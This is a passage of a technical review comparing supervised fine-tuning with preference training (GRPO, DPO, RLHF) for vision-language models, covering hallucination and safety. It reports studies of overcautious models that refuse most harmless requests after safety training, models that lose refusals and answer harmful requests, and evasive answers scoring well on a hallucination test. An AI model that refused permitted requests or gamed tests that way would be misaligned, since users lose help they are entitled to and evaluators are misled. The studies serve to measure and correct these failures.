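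With groups of eight responses, a model with a 30% success rate learns from 94% of its groups, those that mix correct and incorrect answers. A model with a 1% success rate learns from only 7.7%. Larger groups are mixed more often but require more responses. At a 1% success rate, a developer has to sample about 104 responses for each mixed group with groups of eight, and about 116 with groups of 32. Both figures are close to the average of 100 responses needed to get one correct answer.

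For any given average accuracy, groups of answers that are all right or all wrong are more common when success rates vary between questions. Suppose a VLM gets 30% of its training questions right on average, succeeding 60% of the time on half of them and never on the rest. About 49% of groups of eight would then be mixed, compared with 94% if it succeeded 30% of the time on every question. A developer therefore needs to know how often the SFT model solves each question, as well as its average accuracy.

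Uniform groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on text-only mathematics problems, with eight samples per question, in which 59% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) reports that, in a VLM, the share of samples with a reward signal fell from about 60% at the start of GRPO to under 40% later.

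A rise like this can be a good sign, because groups also become uniform when the model learns to answer a question correctly every time. The worrying groups are those in which every answer is wrong. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong questions and relative test performance. This doesn't show that all-wrong questions lower performance, since a weaker model would also fail more questions.

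SFT can make later training less effective by reducing the variety of a model's responses. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter text model on 5,000 coding problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes, then trained each version with GRPO. Longer SFT raised the success rate of a single attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%. But the highest success rate within ten attempts measured during GRPO was 80.6% after one pass of SFT and only 48.1% after 5.8. The longest SFT had also roughly halved the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

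Aphale and Liu attribute the poor results to uniform groups, but these can explain only part of them. With a success rate of 18.7%, about 81% of groups should contain both successes and failures, so the model began with plenty to learn from. In one run, its success rate fell to 2% during GRPO, and uniform groups can't have caused that fall because they produce no update. A fuller evaluation after GRPO showed less damage, with ten-attempt figures of 59.7% and 55.3%. A second model, with 6.7 billion parameters and much higher initial success rates, showed no such decline.

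### What loosens the limit

Preference optimisation takes more sampling when the SFT model is poor, but the SFT model does not set an absolute limit on what it can achieve. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, and neither does the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. At a success rate of 1%, getting a correct answer takes about 100 samples, which is feasible for many developers. At a rate of one in a billion, it takes about a billion samples, so the limit is effectively absolute unless something else changes.

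As the model improves on a hard question, it also gets more groups of answers it can learn from. If training raises its success rate on the question from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight that contain both correct and incorrect answers rises from 7.7% to 34%. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, practice on easier questions can help it begin to solve harder ones. The measured gains from SFT before GRPO are consistent with such a head start, though they could have other causes.

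The most direct change is to lower $\beta$. In the two-response example, halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the optimal probability of the one-in-a-billion response from 0.002% to 33%. Some developers drop the penalty, as *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) did in its experiments with VLMs. Weakening or dropping the penalty is safer with checkable rewards than with a learned reward model, whose errors a small $\beta$ would magnify. Neither change solves the problem of sampling too few successful responses. That project drew four responses for each of 512 prompts at a time, and if every prompt had a 1% success rate, only about 20 of the 512 groups would contain both successes and failures.

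More samples help in proportion to the compute they take, and developers can also reuse the informative ones. *VL-Rethinker* (2025) describes storing responses from mixed groups and training on them again, most often choosing those whose rewards are furthest from their group's average. *Skywork R1V2* uses a similar store. Replaying old successes keeps a batch from filling with uniform groups, but it cannot supply a first success on a question that the model always fails.

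Partial credit can provide a training signal from some of those failures. Wu and colleagues added a reward for reading the Sudoku grid or graph correctly, whatever the final answer. Two wrong answers can then score differently if only one began with a correct reading. This raised final accuracy by up to 6.0 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward requires a known correct reading, which most photographs lack. The best substitute they tried gained 2.2 points in the controlled tasks, and rewards of this kind added as much as 1.3 points on real-world visual reasoning benchmarks.

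When a model fails to produce a successful response, one can be supplied from outside the model. *ADHint* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model can already do and often fails to extend it. Its method samples eight ordinary responses to each question, then eight more with a hint. A training step took 52.8 seconds on average, compared with 41.3 seconds for GRPO with 16 ordinary responses. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* similarly reveals up to 512 tokens of a reference solution and has the model try again.

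*Beyond Where to Look* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) guides a VLM with complete reasoning traces from stronger models, chosen to show how to use visual evidence in reasoning. These traces may differ greatly from what the VLM would write itself, so the method filters them and reweights individual tokens to keep training stable.

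## Invented details and lost refusals learned in fine-tuning

A VLM can learn to hallucinate from a false response, such as one that mentions an absent dog, or from one that is entirely true. If a response correctly gives the number on a licence plate that is too small for the encoder to register, the model has to produce a detail that its visual tokens do not contain. In both cases, the model lowers its loss by guessing. Fine-tuning on images can also weaken the language model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests.

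### How true responses teach a model to guess

Suppose the encoder cannot detect the colour of the luggage straps in a large set of photographs. The straps are black in 60% of them, brown in 25% and red in 15%, and every training response gives the right colour. If nothing else in the pictures hints at the colour, the model minimises its loss by predicting the colours at these frequencies. Its average loss on the colour word then stays at about 0.94, however long training continues. If it always picks the most probable word, it calls every strap black and is wrong 40% of the time. It never answers that the colour is unclear, because no training response does.

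A model whose encoder captures finer detail could learn the correct colours from the same triples. A true response can therefore be good training data for one model but teach another to invent details, whereas a false response is bad for both.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the LLaVA-1.5 paper, provides the main evidence that this happens in practice. Hallucination in detailed descriptions fell significantly when the model received images at a higher resolution, such as 448 × 448 pixels. Higher resolution does not correct false responses in the training data, so those errors cannot be the whole explanation. The paper concludes that a model may tolerate a few false responses but learns to hallucinate when too much of the data describes details the model cannot make out.

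The experiment's result could have a simpler explanation. A model given higher-resolution images can also detect more detail when it answers, so it may hallucinate less even if its tendency to guess is unchanged. A cleaner test would keep the resolution fixed and remove the fine details from half of the training responses. The paper also assumes that LLaVA's descriptions contain little false content, far less than Yu and colleagues estimated.

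Developers can correct false responses before training. *VIGC* (2023) describes a system in which one component writes responses and a second corrects them, referring back to the image as it goes. In a test on 100 images, correction reduced hallucination from 66% to 10%. These figures measure hallucination in the generated text, not in a model trained on it.

*VIGC* also identifies two ways language habits can override the image. Some objects often appear together in training descriptions, so a model that has mentioned a plate may add a fork that isn't there. In a long description, the model may also rely increasingly on the words it has already written and less on the picture. Correct training data can produce both habits.

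### Teaching a model to reject and to decline

Some triples teach a model to reject a false premise. Glória-Silva and colleagues included several kinds in AMALIA-VL's SFT data. In 30% of their invoice questions, they paired the name of one field with the location of another, and the response rejected the pairing and named the field actually there. Other questions gave a transcription for the model to accept or correct. A program can write such examples reliably because it has access to the document's contents.

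Rejecting a false premise is different from admitting that a detail is too small to read. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) addresses uncertainty by collecting questions that tend to induce hallucination. A language model receives each question and its existing answers, without the image, and for ambiguous cases writes a suitable response such as "I don't know".

This method finds inherently ambiguous questions, which may differ from those a particular VLM cannot answer. If people looking at the full photograph agree that a strap is red, the response will probably include that detail, even if the VLM's encoder cannot register the strap. Sampling the VLM's own answers, as Lu and colleagues did to sort questions by difficulty, would fit the examples better to the model.

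### Errors in every sampled response

Comparing a model's own responses cannot correct an error that they all share. When both responses in a DPO pair mention a dog that is not in the image, training raises the probability of that phrase in the preferred response and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two changes largely cancel.

GRPO has the same problem because the weights in each group add up to zero. If every response in the group mentions the dog, the updates to that phrase's probability roughly cancel, whichever response was correct. Even a perfect hallucination detector would lower all their scores equally for mentioning it, and Sun and colleagues' reward model was imperfect.

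Sampling more responses helps if the error is common but not universal. If 5% of responses leave out an invented dog, a set of 32 has an 81% chance of including at least one of them. If the model always mentions the dog, the correction must come from elsewhere. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a set of safety preferences, used responses from 12 VLMs, which are less likely to share one model's mistake. But the model being trained may be very unlikely to write the preferred response itself. OPA-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, starts from corrections to the model's own responses.

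Another approach is to edit the image so that the model's wrong answer becomes right. *DreamRealm* (2026) describes a method that finds a model's errors by sampling repeatedly at a high temperature, then adds other likely errors by listing the possible values of an attribute, such as colour. An image editor makes small changes to the photograph to fit each wrong answer. If the model calls a blue car black, for example, the method can produce a version with a black car and train the model to match each answer to its own picture. The method can use a wrong answer even if the model has never given the right one.

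The method improved results in 16 of 18 combinations of three models and six benchmarks, though this count does not measure the size of the gains. It works best for attributes with a short list of possible values.

### How training on images weakens refusals

Many VLMs start from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested how much of this behaviour remains after vision-language fine-tuning by giving LLaVA-1.5 and its original language model, Vicuna, the same text requests without images. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna answered 9.5% of unsafe requests, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 26.5%. LLaVA-1.5 had become more willing to answer in general, as it also answered more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (91.2%, up from 74.0%).

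Harmful content in the training data was part of the cause. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples, or about 0.04% of LLaVA-1.5's mixture. A model trained without them still answered 22.5% of unsafe requests, a recovery of only 4 of the 17 points lost.

Low-rank updates (LoRA) protected refusals less well than their record on other abilities suggests. With the full data, the LoRA model answered 31.0% of the unsafe requests, more than the fully fine-tuned model. The difference disappeared when Zong and colleagues removed the few flagged examples, so LoRA may have learned more from them than full fine-tuning did.

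Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found a larger loss with LLaMA-2 Chat, which had been through more safety training. Although they filtered both the text and the images before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model gave harmful responses to 54.4% of harmful text requests, up from 10.4%, and to 96.2% when the requests came with images. Its general helpfulness on text barely changed.

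Some of this change was welcome. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68.0% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, and afterwards it refused 19.6%. Both changes probably happened because visual instruction data contains few refusals, so nearly every triple makes the model more likely to begin an answer.

Fine-tuning on images changed weights in layers that earlier work had linked to safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect in text-only models, where ordinary fine-tuning shifts and distorts the internal vectors associated with refusal. A model can therefore lose refusals even when its fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful.

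### What safety triples restore

Zong and colleagues built a dataset called VLGuard to restore refusals. It has 977 harmful images, each with one instruction, and 1,023 harmless images, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction. GPT-4V wrote the text for these roughly 3,000 examples. From the paired instructions, the model learns that whether it should answer or refuse can depend on the instruction, even when the image is the same.

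Further fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples reduced the share of unsafe instructions the model answered from 87.5% to 0.9% for harmless images, and from 72.6% to 0.2% for harmful ones. Text-only safety examples reduced these rates only to 85.1% and 56.6%, so refusals learned from text carried over poorly to images.

When trained on VLGuard alone, the model answered only 41.6% of the harmless text requests that sound dangerous. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to 80.8%, which is lower than LLaVA-1.5's original 91.2% but higher than Vicuna's 74.0%. For harmless requests, human raters had no clear preference between the models before and after safety training.

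### Refusals that depend on wording, images and format

Later tests were less favourable. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that VLGuard's harmful and harmless questions tend to begin with different words. One word opens more than 80% of the harmless questions, and another appears only in harmful ones. They reworded new questions to begin with the opposite group's word and tested 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 on them. The table counts a harmful question as answered if the model answered any of three rewordings.

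| Safety training | Harmful questions answered | After rewording | Harmless questions refused | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard in the SFT mixture | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Paraphrases without the telltale word remained ineffective, which suggests that the word itself was responsible. Safety triples still helped under this test. With a single rewording, the model trained on VLGuard answered 24.7% of harmful questions, compared with 74.4% for the model with no safety training.

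The unlearning method in the table trains the model to turn harmful examples into meaningless internal vectors, without giving it refusals to copy. The resulting model is less sensitive to wording, but about 94% of its replies to the original harmful questions were irrelevant text. Such replies are safe but confuse users who don't know why the model has changed the subject.

An image can also act as a cue to refuse. According to *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on VLGuard refused nearly 50% of safe instructions when they came with a blank white image, and far fewer when they came as text alone. General performance fell by up to 17.11%, and most of the failed responses began with "I'm sorry". Text-only safety training lowered general performance by about 1%.

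Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found that refusals also depend on the form of the requested answer. They asked five VLMs harmful questions, such as which group of people in a photograph uses drugs, and requested either a text answer or a point or box on the image. A model could refuse to answer in text but draw a box around a group when asked to locate it. On questions about social stereotypes, the models refused an average of 75.9% of requests for text but only 16.7% of requests for a location.

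To find the cause, they varied the form of the safety data used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B. The two middle columns show refusals on directly harmful requests, and the last column shows refusals on MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that look sensitive.

| Form of the safety data | Harmful requests for text refused | Harmful requests for a location refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
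| No safety fine-tuning | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Text answers only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% |

Safety data with text answers made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests for a location. Safety data in location form improved refusals of both text and location requests, but without harmless text examples to balance it, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. The text-only data contained 20 refusals and the location-only data contained 100. Those 20 were enough to increase refusals in text, so the small number probably does not explain why the text data failed to improve refusals of location requests.

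### Needless refusals and who writes the responses

The small downside that Zong and colleagues reported depends on their choice of tests, which included few harmless requests with sensitive-looking images. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested such requests directly on LLaVA-CoT, a VLM that writes reasoning traces.

| Safety training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
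|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| Traces from a stronger model | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| The model's own guided traces | 1.7% | 55.9% |

A model that refuses nearly everything will look safe on any test made up only of harmful requests. Yousaf and colleagues argue that models refuse too much partly because they copy another model's threshold for refusing. If $q$ gives the probabilities with which the model that wrote the data produces each response, minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The loss is therefore lowest when the trained model copies that model exactly, including its excessive caution.

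Their alternative has the model write its own training responses. Simply sampling them would reproduce its unsafe behaviour, which is again an error shared across samples, so they guide it in stages:

1. The model reasons about a harmful request after a short safety reminder.
2. It revises the reasoning with guidance about the harm involved.
3. It writes a final response from the revised reasoning, with separate guidance about what to decide.

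For harmless requests, they used the model's ordinary responses. The last two rows of the table cover the same requests, so the 16-point difference comes from the responses. Even so, the model refused nearly twice as many harmless requests as it had before any safety training.

Excessive refusal also limits GRPO by making the responses within a group more uniform. If a model refused each harmless request with a probability of 97.4%, only about 19% of groups of eight responses would contain both answers and refusals, compared with about 95% if the probability were 30.7%.

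*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoided an increase in needless refusals by applying GRPO directly to Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. Half of the reward was for correctly judging whether the image, the text and their combination were safe. The other half was for responding accordingly, and the model lost it by refusing a harmless request. Refusals of harmless requests in MOSSBench fell from 27.0% to 24.3%, while the average score on three tests of resistance to harmful requests rose from 90.6 to 99.2. SFT on VLGuard raised that score to 96.9 but increased needless refusals to 98.3%. Only the GRPO reward penalised needless refusals, but the two methods also used different data, so the gap does not measure the effect of GRPO alone.

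### Safety triples and preference pairs compared

Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of data, but on different models. They used VLGuard triples with LLaMA-2 Chat and preference pairs with Tulu-2, a model of the same design that had not been through RLHF.

| Model and safety training | Harmful responses, text only | Harmful responses, with images | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
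| LLaMA-2 Chat, triples mixed into SFT | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA-2 Chat, triples after SFT | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-2, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Tulu-2, DPO on SPA-VL pairs | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Training on the triples after SFT produced the safest model, but its accuracy on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. That is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped answering in a usable form. DPO lowered accuracy on the same benchmark less, from 63.2% to 50.2%. Mixing the triples into SFT preserved accuracy and nearly eliminated harmful responses to images, but did little to reduce harmful responses to text. Neither kind of data gave better results overall, and a close comparison would be unreliable because the starting models differed.

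The pairs in *SPA-VL* also show why the same responses can suit DPO better than SFT. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V choose the better of two responses on harmlessness and helpfulness. A safety classifier labelled 42.2% of the rejected responses unsafe, but also 11.7% of the preferred ones. DPO can still use a pair whose preferred response is unsafe if the rejected one is worse. SFT on the preferred responses would train the model to imitate all of them, including the unsafe ones.

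Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, tested SFT followed by preference training on the same models. They collected responses from nine VLMs, used two reward models to choose the best response to each request, and fine-tuned on 20,000 of the chosen responses. They then trained on preferences from the full set of 53,101 requests. The table gives the average share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated harmless.

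| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5% | 87.1% | 96.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8% | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0% | 90.5% | 96.4% |

SFT improved safety in the two models that started with weaker safety and slightly reduced it in the one that was already safe. Preference training then improved all three, but it also used more data, so the results do not show that one preference pair improves safety more than one SFT triple. The content of the pairs mattered a great deal. On Qwen2-VL, preference data from RLHF-V, which targets hallucination, left the safety score almost unchanged at 87.2%.

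Some of the preference data compared images instead of responses. Wu and colleagues made 10,115 pairs of images in which the same question was safe with one image and unsafe with the other. For instance, a request for help planning an event becomes unsafe beside a picture of a riot. Training made each response more likely with its own image than with the other. The team edited some images to make them safe and others to make them unsafe, so that traces of editing would not reveal the right answer. Removing these pairs, or replacing one image in each with a random crop of the other, worsened the balance between safety and needless refusals.

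More preference data raised Qwen2-VL's safety score without steadily increasing needless refusals. The score rose from 87.9% with 1,000 examples to 95.9% with 20,000 and 96.9% with the full set, while needless refusals rose from 4.1% to 8.9% and then fell to 6.3%.

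## Experiments with preference training on compared responses

Researchers could test whether weak SFT limits preference training by fine-tuning one copy of a model on good triples and another on poor ones, then giving both the same preference training. Sun and colleagues came close to this design in 2023. Two later studies started from models that had already had thorough SFT and compared DPO with a further round of SFT. They measure what preference data adds at that point, but not how much poor SFT harms the final model.

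### LLaVA-RLHF and its two SFT mixtures

Sun and colleagues compared two SFT mixtures for a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters. The original mixture consisted of LLaVA's 158,000 triples. The improved one kept 98,000 of these and added 122,000 examples based on human annotations: 83,000 yes-or-no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions linked to objects in the photograph.

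They then trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons and ran PPO for about 500 steps, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. The prompts came from 50,000 LLaVA conversations held out from SFT and 22,000 questions with known answers. They called the final model LLaVA-RLHF and used four tests:

- MMBench has nearly 3,000 multiple-choice questions.
- POPE is the yes-or-no test for hallucinated objects.
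- LLaVA-Bench has open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers relative to its own.
- MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions, which Sun and colleagues designed to make a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, with 3 or more only for answers in which it finds no hallucination.

| SFT data | Training after SFT | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
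|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| Original | RLHF, 7B reward model | 40.0 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 1.4 |
| Improved | None | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Improved | RLHF, 7B reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Improved | RLHF, 13B reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Improved | RLHF, 13B reward model with added facts | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

With the original SFT data, RLHF produced small gains on all four tests. Improving the SFT data without preference training produced larger gains on every test, especially MMBench, where the score rose by 13.4 points compared with 1.3 for RLHF. With this reward model, preference training did not make up for poor SFT data.

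However, RLHF helped the weaker model more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, it added 4.4 points on LLaVA-Bench to the weaker model, which was trained on the original data, and 1.5 to the stronger one. On MMBench, the weaker model gained 1.3 points and the stronger one lost 1.3. If poor SFT made preference training ineffective, the weaker model should have gained less. It may have had more room to improve.

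Sun and colleagues did not apply their best version of RLHF, with the larger reward model and added facts, to the model trained on the original SFT data. This would have been the most informative run. If that model had also reached about 94 on LLaVA-Bench, the SFT data would have set no visible limit on that score. If it had stayed near 85, the case for a limit would be much stronger. The MMBench score would probably have stayed low in either case, because no version of RLHF raised it for the model trained on the improved data.

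A text-only study, *Fixing It in Post* (2025), comes closer to filling this gap. It applied DPO to Llama models fine-tuned on three data mixtures. The mixture that gave the best model after SFT still gave the best one after DPO, so the benefit of good SFT data lasted through preference training. This does not show whether the weaker models gained more or less from DPO than the best one.

### What the added SFT data taught

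The two mixtures in LLaVA-RLHF differ in format as well as quality, and the added questions resemble those in two of the tests. Sun and colleagues also added each source to LLaVA's data separately.

| Added to LLaVA's data | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 42.9 | 82.0 | 30.4 | 2.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 48.5 | 79.8 | 34.7 | 1.1 |
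| Captions linked to objects | 37.8 | 77.6 | 46.6 | 1.5 |
| All three | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |

Multiple-choice and yes-or-no training questions each helped most on the test in the same format. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 77% of the questions in POPE, the yes-or-no test, although "yes" is correct for only half of them. After training on the improved mixture, the model answered "yes" to 47%. Some of the gain therefore came from learning to say "no" more often, which may not require seeing the image any better.

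Adding only yes-or-no questions cut the LLaVA-Bench score from 81.0 to 30.4, probably because the model began to answer open questions in a word or two. It is less clear why all three sources together raised the score to 86.3 when each one alone lowered it sharply. Training on several answer formats may help the model infer from the instruction which one to use. Sun and colleagues credit the captions with improving LLaVA-Bench, but the score fell to 46.6 when they added only the captions.

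The model trained with yes-or-no questions also scored 2.0 on MMHal-Bench, almost as high as the best RLHF model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can do well on this test because they contain fewer statements that could be false, so they recommend using it together with LLaVA-Bench.

### The larger reward model and the added facts

The results fit Sun and colleagues' view that a reward model built from their SFT model scored responses poorly. Starting from the same SFT model, trained on the improved data, RLHF added 1.5 points on LLaVA-Bench with the 7-billion-parameter reward model and 7.1 points with the 13-billion-parameter one, which also took higher-resolution images.

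Adding facts, such as human-written captions, is the paper's main idea, but it contributed only another 0.7 points on LLaVA-Bench. It seems to have mattered more for MMHal-Bench, which rose from 1.8 to 2.1, and for MMBench, which recovered from 48.9 to 51.4. That version of RLHF also scored answers against the known correct ones where these existed, so the captions may not account for all of these gains.

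The evidence that RLHF reduced hallucination is weak. In the detailed MMHal-Bench results, GPT-4 found a hallucination in 76% of the original LLaVA's answers, 67% after SFT on the improved data and 68% after the best version of RLHF. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the figures were 84%, 55% and 57%. Better SFT data reduced how many answers contained hallucinations, and RLHF then raised the score mainly by making answers more informative. The original LLaVA scores 1.55 in these detailed results but 1.3 in the comparison of training methods, a difference almost as large as the gain from 1.8 to 2.1.

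In one of the paper's examples, the model's answer became more informative but less reliable after RLHF. The photograph shows an airport with a sign welcoming people to Houston, Texas. Before RLHF, the model answered that it was the Houston airport. Afterwards, its answer named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and stated that the sign gave the airport's name. The sign's text, as quoted in the reference answer, names only the city and state.

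The gain on LLaVA-Bench came mostly from reasoning questions, where the score rose from 95.0 to 109.5. (A score above 100 means GPT-4 rated the answers higher than its own.) Scores for conversation and description rose by about four points each. Sun and colleagues penalised long answers to conversation and description prompts but slightly rewarded them for reasoning prompts. They note that automatic judges may favour longer answers, so length could explain part of the gain.

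The human comparisons may have contained errors too. In one worked example for the crowdworkers, about a cat on a sofa, the first response is labelled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation, the second is the accurate one.

Sun and colleagues also used their best reward model to filter SFT data. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's triples and fine-tuned on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 without filtering, and the other tests barely changed. They give two explanations for the small gains, that SFT never shows the model its own mistakes, even when the responses are well chosen, and that the reward model was still too weak.

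### DPO or more SFT from the same starting model

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with further SFT in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. They built VLMs from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 vision encoders, and trained all the weights with SFT on 3.2 million visual questions, conversations and captions. They then trained one copy of each model with DPO on pairs of responses from a public preference dataset, and gave the other copy further SFT on only the preferred responses.

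The table gives average scores over 16 benchmarks for a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

| Examples in the second stage | Further SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 56.4 | 60.4 |
| 5,000 | 57.6 | 60.6 |
| 10,000 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| 20,000 | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| 40,000 | 59.5 | 61.3 |

DPO on 3,000 pairs produced a better model than SFT on 40,000 examples. With 20,000 examples, DPO also outscored SFT by 1.6 to 2.7 points at every language-model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The lead was largest on questions about text, charts and visual detail, and small on questions that depend more on knowledge.

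The tables list no score for the starting model, so it is unclear whether DPO is far more efficient, as these figures suggest. Song and colleagues used batches of 256 examples, so one pass over 3,000 pairs is about 12 updates, and the learning rate for DPO was a fifth of the rate for SFT. DPO may therefore have changed the model very little. In that case, 60.4 would be close to the starting score, and SFT would have damaged the model before partly repairing it with more data.

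Two other results fit this reading. The SFT model scored 41.7 on a test of depth and distance in images when trained on 3,000 examples, while the DPO model scored 57.2. The SFT model reached 59.1 with 40,000 examples. On MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, the SFT model scored 34.7 and the DPO model 46.8. Song and colleagues suggest that the preference data overlaps with MMLU's subjects, but both models trained on the same questions and preferred responses, so overlap alone cannot explain the gap.

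The format of the preferred responses explains some of the damage. The first stage used mostly short answers, while some of the preference data contained long responses with special markers around the reasoning. Song and colleagues varied the share of these long responses for a model whose language model has 3 billion parameters. When the share rose from none to 80%, the average score after SFT fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the average after DPO held steady. SFT teaches the model to copy the new format, which is likely to lower its scores on benchmarks that expect a short answer.

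When training used only pairs whose preferred response had fewer than 30 words, DPO's lead over SFT shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8 with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it shrank from 1.7 to 0.5, and SFT was ahead by 0.8 on knowledge questions. SFT handles short responses well, and they may also suit DPO less because the two responses in a pair differ less. The size of DPO's advantage therefore depends heavily on the data.

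A smaller comparison in *Metis-SPECS* (2025) gave similar results. With equal amounts of data, SFT learned the trained answer format fastest, DPO did better when the test required a different format, and DPO with an added SFT loss generalised best. Song and colleagues also tried combining DPO with an SFT loss and a third objective. This method averaged 61.5, compared with 61.0 for DPO and 59.4 for SFT.

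In a further series of DPO runs with fixed settings, the average peaked at 61.4 with 60,000 pairs and fell to 54.7 with 150,000. Song and colleagues suggest that a different learning rate or weight decay might prevent such declines.

They also tested the released LLaVA-RLHF model on their 16 benchmarks. It averaged 34.6, compared with 33.1 for a LLaVA model they fine-tuned on the LLaVA-RLHF project's SFT data. This gives Sun and colleagues' results some support from tests they did not choose, but the RLHF model had the advantage of learning from a larger reward model.

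### Changes in the vision encoder

Because Song and colleagues trained all the weights, they could test whether DPO changed how the model encodes images. They detached the encoder and connector from the language model, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on their output to name the object in ImageNet photographs. With a mid-sized encoder and the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, accuracy was 50.5% after DPO and 48.5% after further SFT. When the classifier labelled each patch of an image, the scores were 30.9% after DPO and 30.2% after further SFT.

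These differences are modest, and the size of the attached language model mattered more. An encoder trained by DPO with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than one trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. More preference data improved scores on visual questions under both methods, but improved the encoder only under DPO.

To explain the difference, Song and colleagues mapped how strongly each loss acts on each part of an image. In one example, the question is whether there are curtains on the window. Both responses begin by confirming that there are, but one then describes a floral pattern and the other white curtains. The shared opening largely cancels in DPO, so the update depends mostly on the detail that differs, whereas SFT trains on every word of the preferred response. In the maps, the DPO gradient was concentrated on the relevant region and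 the SFT gradient was more scattered. When the instruction was to describe the whole image, the two maps looked alike. The maps cover selected examples, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it.

Song and colleagues then tested whether the improved encoders would help a new model. They froze each encoder, attached it to a fresh 1.5-billion-parameter language model and trained the rest on 737,000 examples. They call the DPO-based recipe PIVOT, short for "Preference-Instructed Vision OpTimization".

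| Encoder | Unchanged | After SFT in both stages | After SFT, then DPO (PIVOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million parameters | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

With PIVOT, the smaller SigLIP2 encoder outperformed the unchanged larger one. But in every row, SFT alone produced more than half of the total gain. These results support following large-scale SFT with a little DPO rather than replacing SFT with DPO.

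The encoder results weaken one argument for a fixed limit, because preference training can improve the visual tokens if developers do not freeze the encoder. Results from training with checkable rewards also weaken it. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) reports perception scores of 77.2% after reinforcement learning and 75.7% after SFT on captions. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that every training method it tested improved perception, except SFT on images and text.

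Song and colleagues first trained all their own models on the same 3.2 million examples, so the experiments cannot show what DPO would do for a model with poor SFT or none. They also acknowledge that only DPO used the rejected responses, and suggest finding a way to include them in SFT for a fairer test.

### Putting the model's mistakes into SFT

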